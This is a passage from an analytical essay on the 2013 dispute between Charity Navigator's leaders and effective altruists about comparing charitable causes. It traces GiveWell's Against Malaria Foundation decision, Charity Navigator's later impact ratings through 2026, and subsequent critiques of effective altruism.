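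Several readers doubted that this was typical. One found helping people in person far more satisfying than sending money to GiveWell's charities, but sent the money because he had reasoned that he should. He was happy to call effective altruists "cold optimizers". He expected them to drop a charity as soon as the evidence favoured another, and thought they should. Another reader asked what Karnofsky would do if he woke up passionate about a soup kitchen and indifferent to GiveWell. Karnofsky answered that it would be a tough decision and that there was "a real chance" he would choose the soup kitchen.

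Karnofsky's answer was candid, and it shows that he gave his own feelings more weight than a purely calculating donor would. But he was describing his motives, and Berger and Penna had called the *logic* cold. A warm-hearted donor and a cold one can make the same comparison and reach the same ranking. The example of the triage nurse is a better answer to the charge, because most people don't think a nurse is cruel for sending someone with a cough to the back of the queue.

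### If everyone gave this way

Berger and Penna asked what would happen to the arts, local charities and medical research "if we all followed" GiveWell's approach. They seem to have imagined everyone's money going permanently to the same few charities. But effective altruists ask where one more donation would do the most good, and the answer changes as charities receive more money.

Suppose a group of donors wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and has $6 million between them. The figures here are invented.

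| Cause | Cost of preventing one death | Most it can use | What it receives | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | $4,000 | $2 million | $2 million | 500 |
| Tuberculosis treatment | $5,000 | $3 million | $3 million | 600 |
| Smoke alarms in the donors' own country | $10,000 | $5 million | $1 million | 100 |

The first $2 million goes to bed nets. After that, another dollar for nets achieves nothing, so the next $3 million pays for tuberculosis treatment and the last $1 million for smoke alarms. The donors prevent 1,200 deaths. If they had all kept giving to bed nets because nets ranked first, they would have prevented 500 and left $4 million unused. The same reasoning applies to choosing a career. If everyone took lucrative jobs in order to donate, charities would run short of staff, and working for one would become more useful.

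On 26 November 2013, the day after the essay appeared, GiveWell stopped recommending its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)* gives the reasons. GiveWell had tracked $10.6 million in donations made on its advice, and the foundation held enough to buy about 4 million nets. It had previously distributed at most a few hundred thousand at a time, through nonprofit partners. To use the new money, the foundation had to negotiate with national governments, which could often get nets from larger funders that asked for less data in return. The foundation disagreed that it had no room for more money, and said it could distribute every net it could buy if it were willing to tolerate high rates of theft. GiveWell (2013) then recommended GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and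 two programmes that treat people for parasitic worms.

This is good evidence that GiveWell did not intend to direct money to one charity forever. But real charities don't reach the limit of what they can use as neatly as the ones in the table. GiveWell thought the world was still short of nets, so the cause could use more money even though a single charity had run out of room for it. It also thought that $30 million to $40 million might have solved the problem by letting the foundation supply a whole country on its own. In that case, a donor looking only at the effect of the next dollar would miss that a huge gift might do a lot even though a modest one would do little.

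The episode also shows the danger of herding among donors. Thousands of dollars from one donor would not have changed how the foundation worked, but millions from donors reading the same list did. GiveWell concluded that it should think harder about cases where its recommendation changes a charity's scale.

Berger and Penna were also right that some causes would lose out. The donors in the example would need more than $10 million before they had anything left for an opera house, and since they care only about preventing deaths, they would first look for another way to do that. A sympathetic reviewer had already conceded the point in September 2013, in a review of Friedman's book on the blog Bayesian Investor. He rejected Friedman's argument that donors' varied goals would keep charities varied, and expected that widespread effective giving would "drastically reduce the diversity of charitable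 goals", with diminishing returns as the main limit. He did not think this was a good reason to object, and doubted that more than a few percent of people would ever give this way. The outcome "if we all followed" is therefore less comforting than the table suggests, though it was a remote prospect in 2013. When GiveWell asked its major donors how it had changed their giving, the most common answer was that they would otherwise have given a similar amount to another international charity, not to a local cause such as a museum.

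Work that is hard to measure is at a disadvantage even when there is plenty of money. In December 2013 GiveWell wrote that rigorous studies are difficult, expensive and slow, and that charities very rarely have such a study of their own work. Chappell replies that if a preference for measurable results does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for it. He is right about the principle, but a donor in 2013 who followed GiveWell's list also accepted GiveWell's standards of evidence.

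Berger and Penna's last prediction was that experts would take over from individual donors. Experts were far from doing so. Schambra reported in the Hudson Institute's *The Coming Showdown Between Philanthrolocalism and Effective Altruism* that 73 percent of American giving in 2011 came from individuals and 14 percent from foundations. The experts also disagreed at times. Giving What We Can kept the Against Malaria Foundation on its own list in *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), published nine days after MacAskill's reply, though it said its disagreement with GiveWell was smaller than it looked.

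Jeff Kaufman wanted evaluators that differed much more in their values. His *Multiple Cause-Neutral Charity Evaluators* (2013) came out the day after the essay. He did not mention Berger and Penna, and may not have read them, but he described a reaction much like theirs. He wrote that GiveWell was the only organisation asking where money could do the most good, so people who disliked its values might reject the whole idea of comparing causes. He proposed founding more evaluators that would ask the same question starting from different values. The nearest existing example was Effective Animal Activism, which rated charities for people who care a lot about animals. Kaufman had volunteered for it, although he thought its evidence was weak and was not sure that animal suffering mattered at all.

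His proposal would address the complaint that one small group's values decide which causes count. A donor who cares about art or local ties could consult an evaluator that gives them more weight. The proposal would not satisfy Penna, because each of these evaluators would still tell some donors that their money could do more good in another cause.

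## What happened to the dispute after 2013

Charity Navigator did not become the kind of evaluator Kaufman wanted, one that compares causes. For several years after the essay, it could not even tell donors which charities in a given cause got the best results, the approach Berger and Penna had recommended.

### The missing wheel

Berger left Charity Navigator suddenly in 2015. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, John P. Dugan, the founder and board chairman, wanted a successor who knew technology. Michael Thatcher, who had held a senior role at Microsoft, took over in August. Around the time Berger left, he compared the ratings to a tricycle, with finances and governance as the two small wheels and results as the big one. He thought donors should still watch finances and governance, because "today's results can be tomorrow's bankruptcy". But in 2015 a charity's rating was based half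 on finances and half on governance, and did not include results.

Many charities disliked the ratings. Berger summarised what nonprofit leaders told him when he first arrived as "You guys are doing more harm than good" (Kelly 2015). The American Humane Association, for example, got one star for financial health after a new chief executive cut back its programmes to end several years of deficits, which she called putting the house in order. Charity Navigator's formula rewarded growth, so the cuts lowered the association's rating.

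MacAskill also attacked the ratings in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. He pointed out that a hypothetical charity that gave doughnuts to police officers could score very well if it kept its overheads low. His real example was Books for Africa, which had a near-perfect score although he saw no good evidence that its programme worked. But the book conflated overhead with chief executives' pay. Charity Navigator displayed executive pay prominently and published lists of highly paid executives at low-rated charities, but did not count pay towards its star ratings.

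When a critic went through the book online, MacAskill conceded that he had been unfair to Charity Navigator about pay, apologised and corrected his list of errata. He suggested that he might have been careless because he was still cross about Berger and Penna's essay, which had come out while he was writing. Each side had misrepresented the other, but Berger and Penna's mistake was more serious because their charge of hypocrisy depended on advice that GiveWell had rejected. MacAskill's criticism of overhead is still valid after his correction, since lower overheads did raise a charity's score.

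The harshest attack came from Doug White, who had worked out the first calculations for Dugan's ratings in late 2000. In *Charity Navigator Must Grow Up or Shut Down* (2016), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he called the organisation "far worse than nothing". That week CBS had cited Charity Navigator in a report on the Wounded Warrior Project, a veterans' charity that spent 60 percent of its budget on programmes. White thought the charity might well have problems, but objected that this percentage could not show whether it was helping anyone. He also reported that Charity Navigator had put its results ratings on hold. Charity Navigator explained on its website that "most organizations are not yet truly working on a results basis".

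### Impact ratings, one cause at a time

In October 2020 Charity Navigator, which had failed to build an impact rating of its own, bought ImpactMatters, a small evaluator founded by the economist Dean Karlan and his former student Elijah Goldberg. ImpactMatters measured results per dollar and compared each charity with others in the same cause, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Bolsters Its Ability to Measure Charity Results, Not Just Spending* (2020). In the combined score, impact counted for 60 percent, and finance and accountability for 40. The Gates Foundation gave $375,000 towards the purchase and the work that followed. Cheney (2020), in *Charity raters join forces to measure impact at scale*, described the deal as part of a continuing shift towards rating charities by what they achieve per dollar.

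At first the change affected few charities. ImpactMatters had rated about 1,100, while Charity Navigator had just expanded its ratings from about 9,000 charities to about 160,000, mostly by automating the analysis of tax forms. The charities ImpactMatters had rated worked on eight causes, including hunger, homelessness and clean water. ImpactMatters did not rate religious charities and had not yet tried to rate advocacy or research.

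A charity got 0 points for impact if it published too little to judge, 50 if it published enough but was not cost-effective, 75 if it was cost-effective, and 100 if it was highly cost-effective. A programme meant to raise poor people's incomes got 100 if it added more than $1.50 to those incomes for each dollar spent, and 75 if it added more than 85 cents. Some programmes could therefore count as cost-effective while raising people's incomes by less than handing them the money would, unless the gains lasted beyond the period counted.

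Effective altruists complained that donors could not use Charity Navigator's scores to compare charities across causes. A charity that restores sight and one that helps veterans claim disability benefits could both get 100. In *How effective are the “Best Charities by Cause” organizations*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one contributor said that Charity Navigator's lists mixed charities GiveWell recommended with American ones that were probably ten times less effective. Another was "cautiously impressed" by the method for comparing charities within a cause but said that comparison between causes "doesn't exist".

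Goldberg answered such complaints well. He argued that some donors will switch charities but not causes, so ratings within a cause can improve gifts that GiveWell will never influence. This is the best argument for the kind of evaluator Berger had wanted, and people can accept it without thinking that comparing causes is wrong. Goldberg also admitted that ImpactMatters had probably not moved much money before the sale.

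### The guide dog returns

In December 2022 Charity Navigator published an introduction to effective altruism in its own advice for donors. *How Can You Do the Most Good with Your Donations?*, by Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene of Harvard University, tells donors to look for causes that are big, neglected and tractable. This means that the problem affects many individuals, other donors have missed it, and someone has a plausible way to solve it. The article names global health, animal welfare and protecting humanity's long-term future as causes that offer exceptional opportunities.

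Caviola and Greene's main example is the one that Berger and Penna had called a "Sophie's Choice". They write that supporting a guide dog from birth to retirement costs about $70,000 in a country like the United States, while surgery to prevent or reverse a severe visual impairment costs around $100 in some parts of the world. At those prices, one dog costs as much as 700 operations. They avoided Singer's medical mistake by choosing cataracts, but $100 is a low price. At the $1,000 that GiveWell had roughly estimated in 2017, one dog would cost as much as 70 operations.

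The article is polite to donors who disagree, acknowledging that these tradeoffs may be uncomfortable and that many people prefer traditional approaches. It also misleadingly claims that Charity Navigator's impact ratings provide "the same type of analysis". Those ratings could help a donor choose between two eye-surgery charities, but not between eye surgery and guide dogs.

### Could Charity Navigator rank everything?

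Charity Navigator next looked into scoring every charity on its site by impact. It commissioned a study from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which spent about 100 hours on it in April and May 2024. Charity Navigator rated over 230,000 charities and could spare about one full-time worker to build the new system, and less to maintain it. It wanted to score charities only within broad causes, because it thought donors preferred this. Berger and Penna had defended the same limit as a moral principle.

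Rethink Priorities' *Impact ranking database* examines three methods and advises against all of them.

The first was to train a machine-learning model to predict a charity's cost-effectiveness from its characteristics. Researchers would have to evaluate many charities by hand to give the model examples to learn from, and its predictions might still be poor.

The second was to have a large language model read about each charity and score it. Tax forms contain too little information for this, so someone would have to collect material from thousands of websites. They would also have to write and test separate instructions for different causes. Rethink Priorities also doubted that the models of 2024 could produce accurate estimates. Language models have improved greatly since then, but even a very good model cannot report results that a charity never collected.

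The third was to rank types of work and give each charity the score of its type. This would be easier, but the existing classifications put strong and weak charities in the same group.

An error rate of one percent under any of these methods would produce about 2,300 wrong ratings, and each could take money from a charity that deserved it. Rethink Priorities instead suggested a short list of highly effective charities, with sections for donors who had already chosen a cause and a lesson on how to give well.

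The study also shows that an evaluator who defines causes broadly could make many of the comparisons Berger and Penna condemned without breaking their rule. Rethink Priorities treated all human health, anywhere in the world, as one cause, because a broader cause contains bigger differences between charities and so gives donors more to gain. Charity Navigator's health listings included both the Against Malaria Foundation and a charity called Mini Magic Therapy Horses. Under that definition, comparing the two would be a within-cause comparison, as would comparing St. Jude with the hospital in Malanje.

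Rethink Priorities could not find a workable definition of impact for arts and culture, and even with Charity Navigator's help it struggled to think of arts charities that would clearly score high or low. Berger and Penna had worried about what would happen to the arts if donors compared causes. But this difficulty arises in comparing arts charities with each other, and they had wanted donors to look for the best performers within a cause.

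### The ratings in 2025 and 2026

Charity Navigator's star ratings still do not compare causes. Its *Impact & Measurement* describes how it now calculates a cost per outcome and labels it reasonable, borderline or unreasonable compared with peers that work in a similar way. Charity Navigator also rates some programmes as highly cost-effective, cost-effective or not cost-effective, using a separate method for each type of programme. On another page, it invites donors to browse for highly rated charities working on "the causes closest to your heart".

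Even these ratings cover few charities. Charity Navigator's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 242,627 rated charities, of which 9,784, or about 4 percent, had a score for impact and measurement. Nearly all had a score for accountability and finance. Fewer than 4 percent had a cost-effectiveness rating, because the impact and measurement score can also come from a charity's measurement practices, such as whether it has a system for evaluating its work. Charity Navigator added these practices after finding that analysing programmes one by one was too slow. A charity can score well on them and still run a programme that achieves little.

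Charity Navigator is trying to close the gap by having charities report more. In October 2025 Charity Navigator (2025) announced a partnership with True Impact, a company that helps nonprofits measure and describe their results. Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) describes the new tool, which it opened first to 500 charities. A charity picks a cause category, enters its budget and outcomes, and marks each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. The tool then calculates the cost per outcome. According to *The 2026 New Enhanced Encompass Rating System* (2026), Charity Navigator expects to integrate the tool fully in 2027, fifteen years after it promised that results would count for the largest part of the score.

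Thatcher is much friendlier to effective altruism than Berger was. In *Michael Thatcher* (2026), a video interview on an effective altruism website, he calls Charity Navigator "the top of the funnel". He says people begin by giving emotionally and then start to ask questions, and Charity Navigator helps them at that point. He credits effective altruists with finding where a gift can do the most. But he also says that causes "grab you by the heart" and that a donor should then work out how to be most effective "there", which is close to the essay's advice. Thatcher treats comparing causes as a later step that some donors will take with other organisations' help, whereas Berger and Penna had told donors not to compare them.

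### For donors or for recipients

Later critics of effective altruism repeated some of the essay's words, including "elitist", but most of them were worried about the people receiving help. Berger and Penna had defended the donor's freedom to choose, and none of the seven harms they listed concerned whether recipients had any say in the help they received.

Schambra came closest to the essay's position, since he also wanted to protect ordinary donors from experts, but he rejected its main argument. In his defence of local giving, published by the Hudson Institute, he mocked advisers who tell donors to pick any cause they fancy and then calculate "down to the third decimal" how best to pursue it. He agreed with effective altruists that the choice of cause matters more. He also called appeals to donor intent a "quick, cheap way" to avoid debating what giving is for. Schambra wanted localists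 to argue that giving at home is morally better, which means defending a ranking of their own. He mentioned Berger as a past opponent in a debate about ratings but did not mention the essay.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein began a 2016 review of books by Singer and MacAskill with the example of Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, who lived frugally and left over $1 million to her library and seven local schools. Berger and Penna would have approved of Snowden's gifts, while effective altruism implies that she should have given the money elsewhere. But Rubenstein thought the movement could answer complaints about personal giving, because its members can treat such gifts as part of their personal spending.

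Rubenstein was more worried about what the movement taught its members. Rubenstein argued that stories about rescuing people from burning buildings, like the one MacAskill had used against Berger and Penna, encourage donors to see themselves as heroes and poor people as helpless, and that effective altruists made little effort to talk with the people they wanted to help. Rubenstein proposed an organisation roughly like GiveWell that would also consider justice, equality and whether a gift gives poor people more power, but did not ask effective altruists to stop comparing causes.

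This criticism grew louder after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. *Questioning the ultimate effects of Effective Altruism* (Carmichael, 2023) collected the objections that followed, with replies to each. One was that the movement was elitist because a small, wealthy group made decisions for billions of people who could not hold it to account. Earlier critics had called it elitist because they thought its experts looked down on ordinary donors. Some also complained that money had moved from global poverty to research on preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, and that this suited the computer scientists in the movement.

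Berger and Penna had feared that donors would lose control over philanthropy. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein, whom Carmichael quotes, made nearly the opposite complaint. They wrote that effective altruism was supposed to restrain rich donors from spending wastefully, but had failed to limit those donors' control. Carmichael replies that the charge of elitism applies to large-scale philanthropy in general. This is fair, but it doesn't help a movement that claims to give better than everyone else. Carmichael's article doesn't name Berger or Penna.

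Berger and Penna could themselves have argued that GiveWell gave recipients too little say. That argument would have fitted Charity Navigator's work better than a defence of whatever donors happened to prefer. Charity Navigator had planned to include a test for "constituent voice" in its ratings, and it still rates charities partly on whether they collect feedback from the people they serve and act on it.

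In 2024 the philosopher Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism in *Wired*. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser 2024) reports a reply by another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew. On Pettigrew's reading, Wenar argued that the charities GiveWell recommends do harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure which effects a gift will have. Pettigrew thought neither point justified giving up on the movement. He added that keeping charity local would abandon the people in greatest need, since most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty.

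Schliesser thought that Pettigrew had missed part of Wenar's argument, that aid from far away predictably benefits the people who work in aid and distorts local power. He also pointed out that South Korea had grown rich within a generation and that foreign charity was probably not an important reason, so better institutions and freer trade might do more for poor people than donations. Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher whom Carmichael quotes, answers arguments of this kind by saying that individuals can decide only what they themselves will do, and that nobody condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of ending its causes.

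Schliesser compares causes himself when he argues that political reform may do more good than bed nets. Rubenstein also wanted donors to compare causes by more than one standard. Both critics are closer to MacAskill than to Berger and Penna on whether donors should compare causes.

### How much money the experts direct

Berger and Penna had predicted that experts would end up deciding where donations go. A decade later, the movement was still very far from this for American giving as a whole. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) puts annual donations in the United States at $500 billion, 1 percent of which is $5 billion. By 2016 GiveWell estimated that it had directed more than $172 million since its founding in 2007. It would have to direct about 29 times that amount every year to reach 1 percent of today's total. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund planned to give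 away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, which would have been at most 0.2 percent, but the fund closed within the year.

Charity Navigator's users still spread their money widely. Charity Navigator reports that 64,372 donors gave $50.2 million through its site to 25,286 charities in the year to June 2025, an average of about $2,000 per charity. Its short lists of recommended charities raised about $7.7 million. Much of that went to disaster relief in the United States, more or less as Berger and Penna would have hoped. The list for the California wildfires raised $2.8 million, while the list for programmes that had lost American foreign aid raised about $608,000.

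Within effective altruism, the prediction was closer to the truth. GiveWell Labs, which Karnofsky had mentioned in 2013, grew into Open Philanthropy, a separate funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff choose grants mainly on behalf of one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Carmichael quotes critics inside the movement who complained that it relied on a few technology billionaires and had reason to adopt their views. The experts in these cases depended on a few very rich donors rather than taking the decision away from them. When Bankman-Fried's money disappeared, the people who had expected to spend it could no longer carry out their plans.
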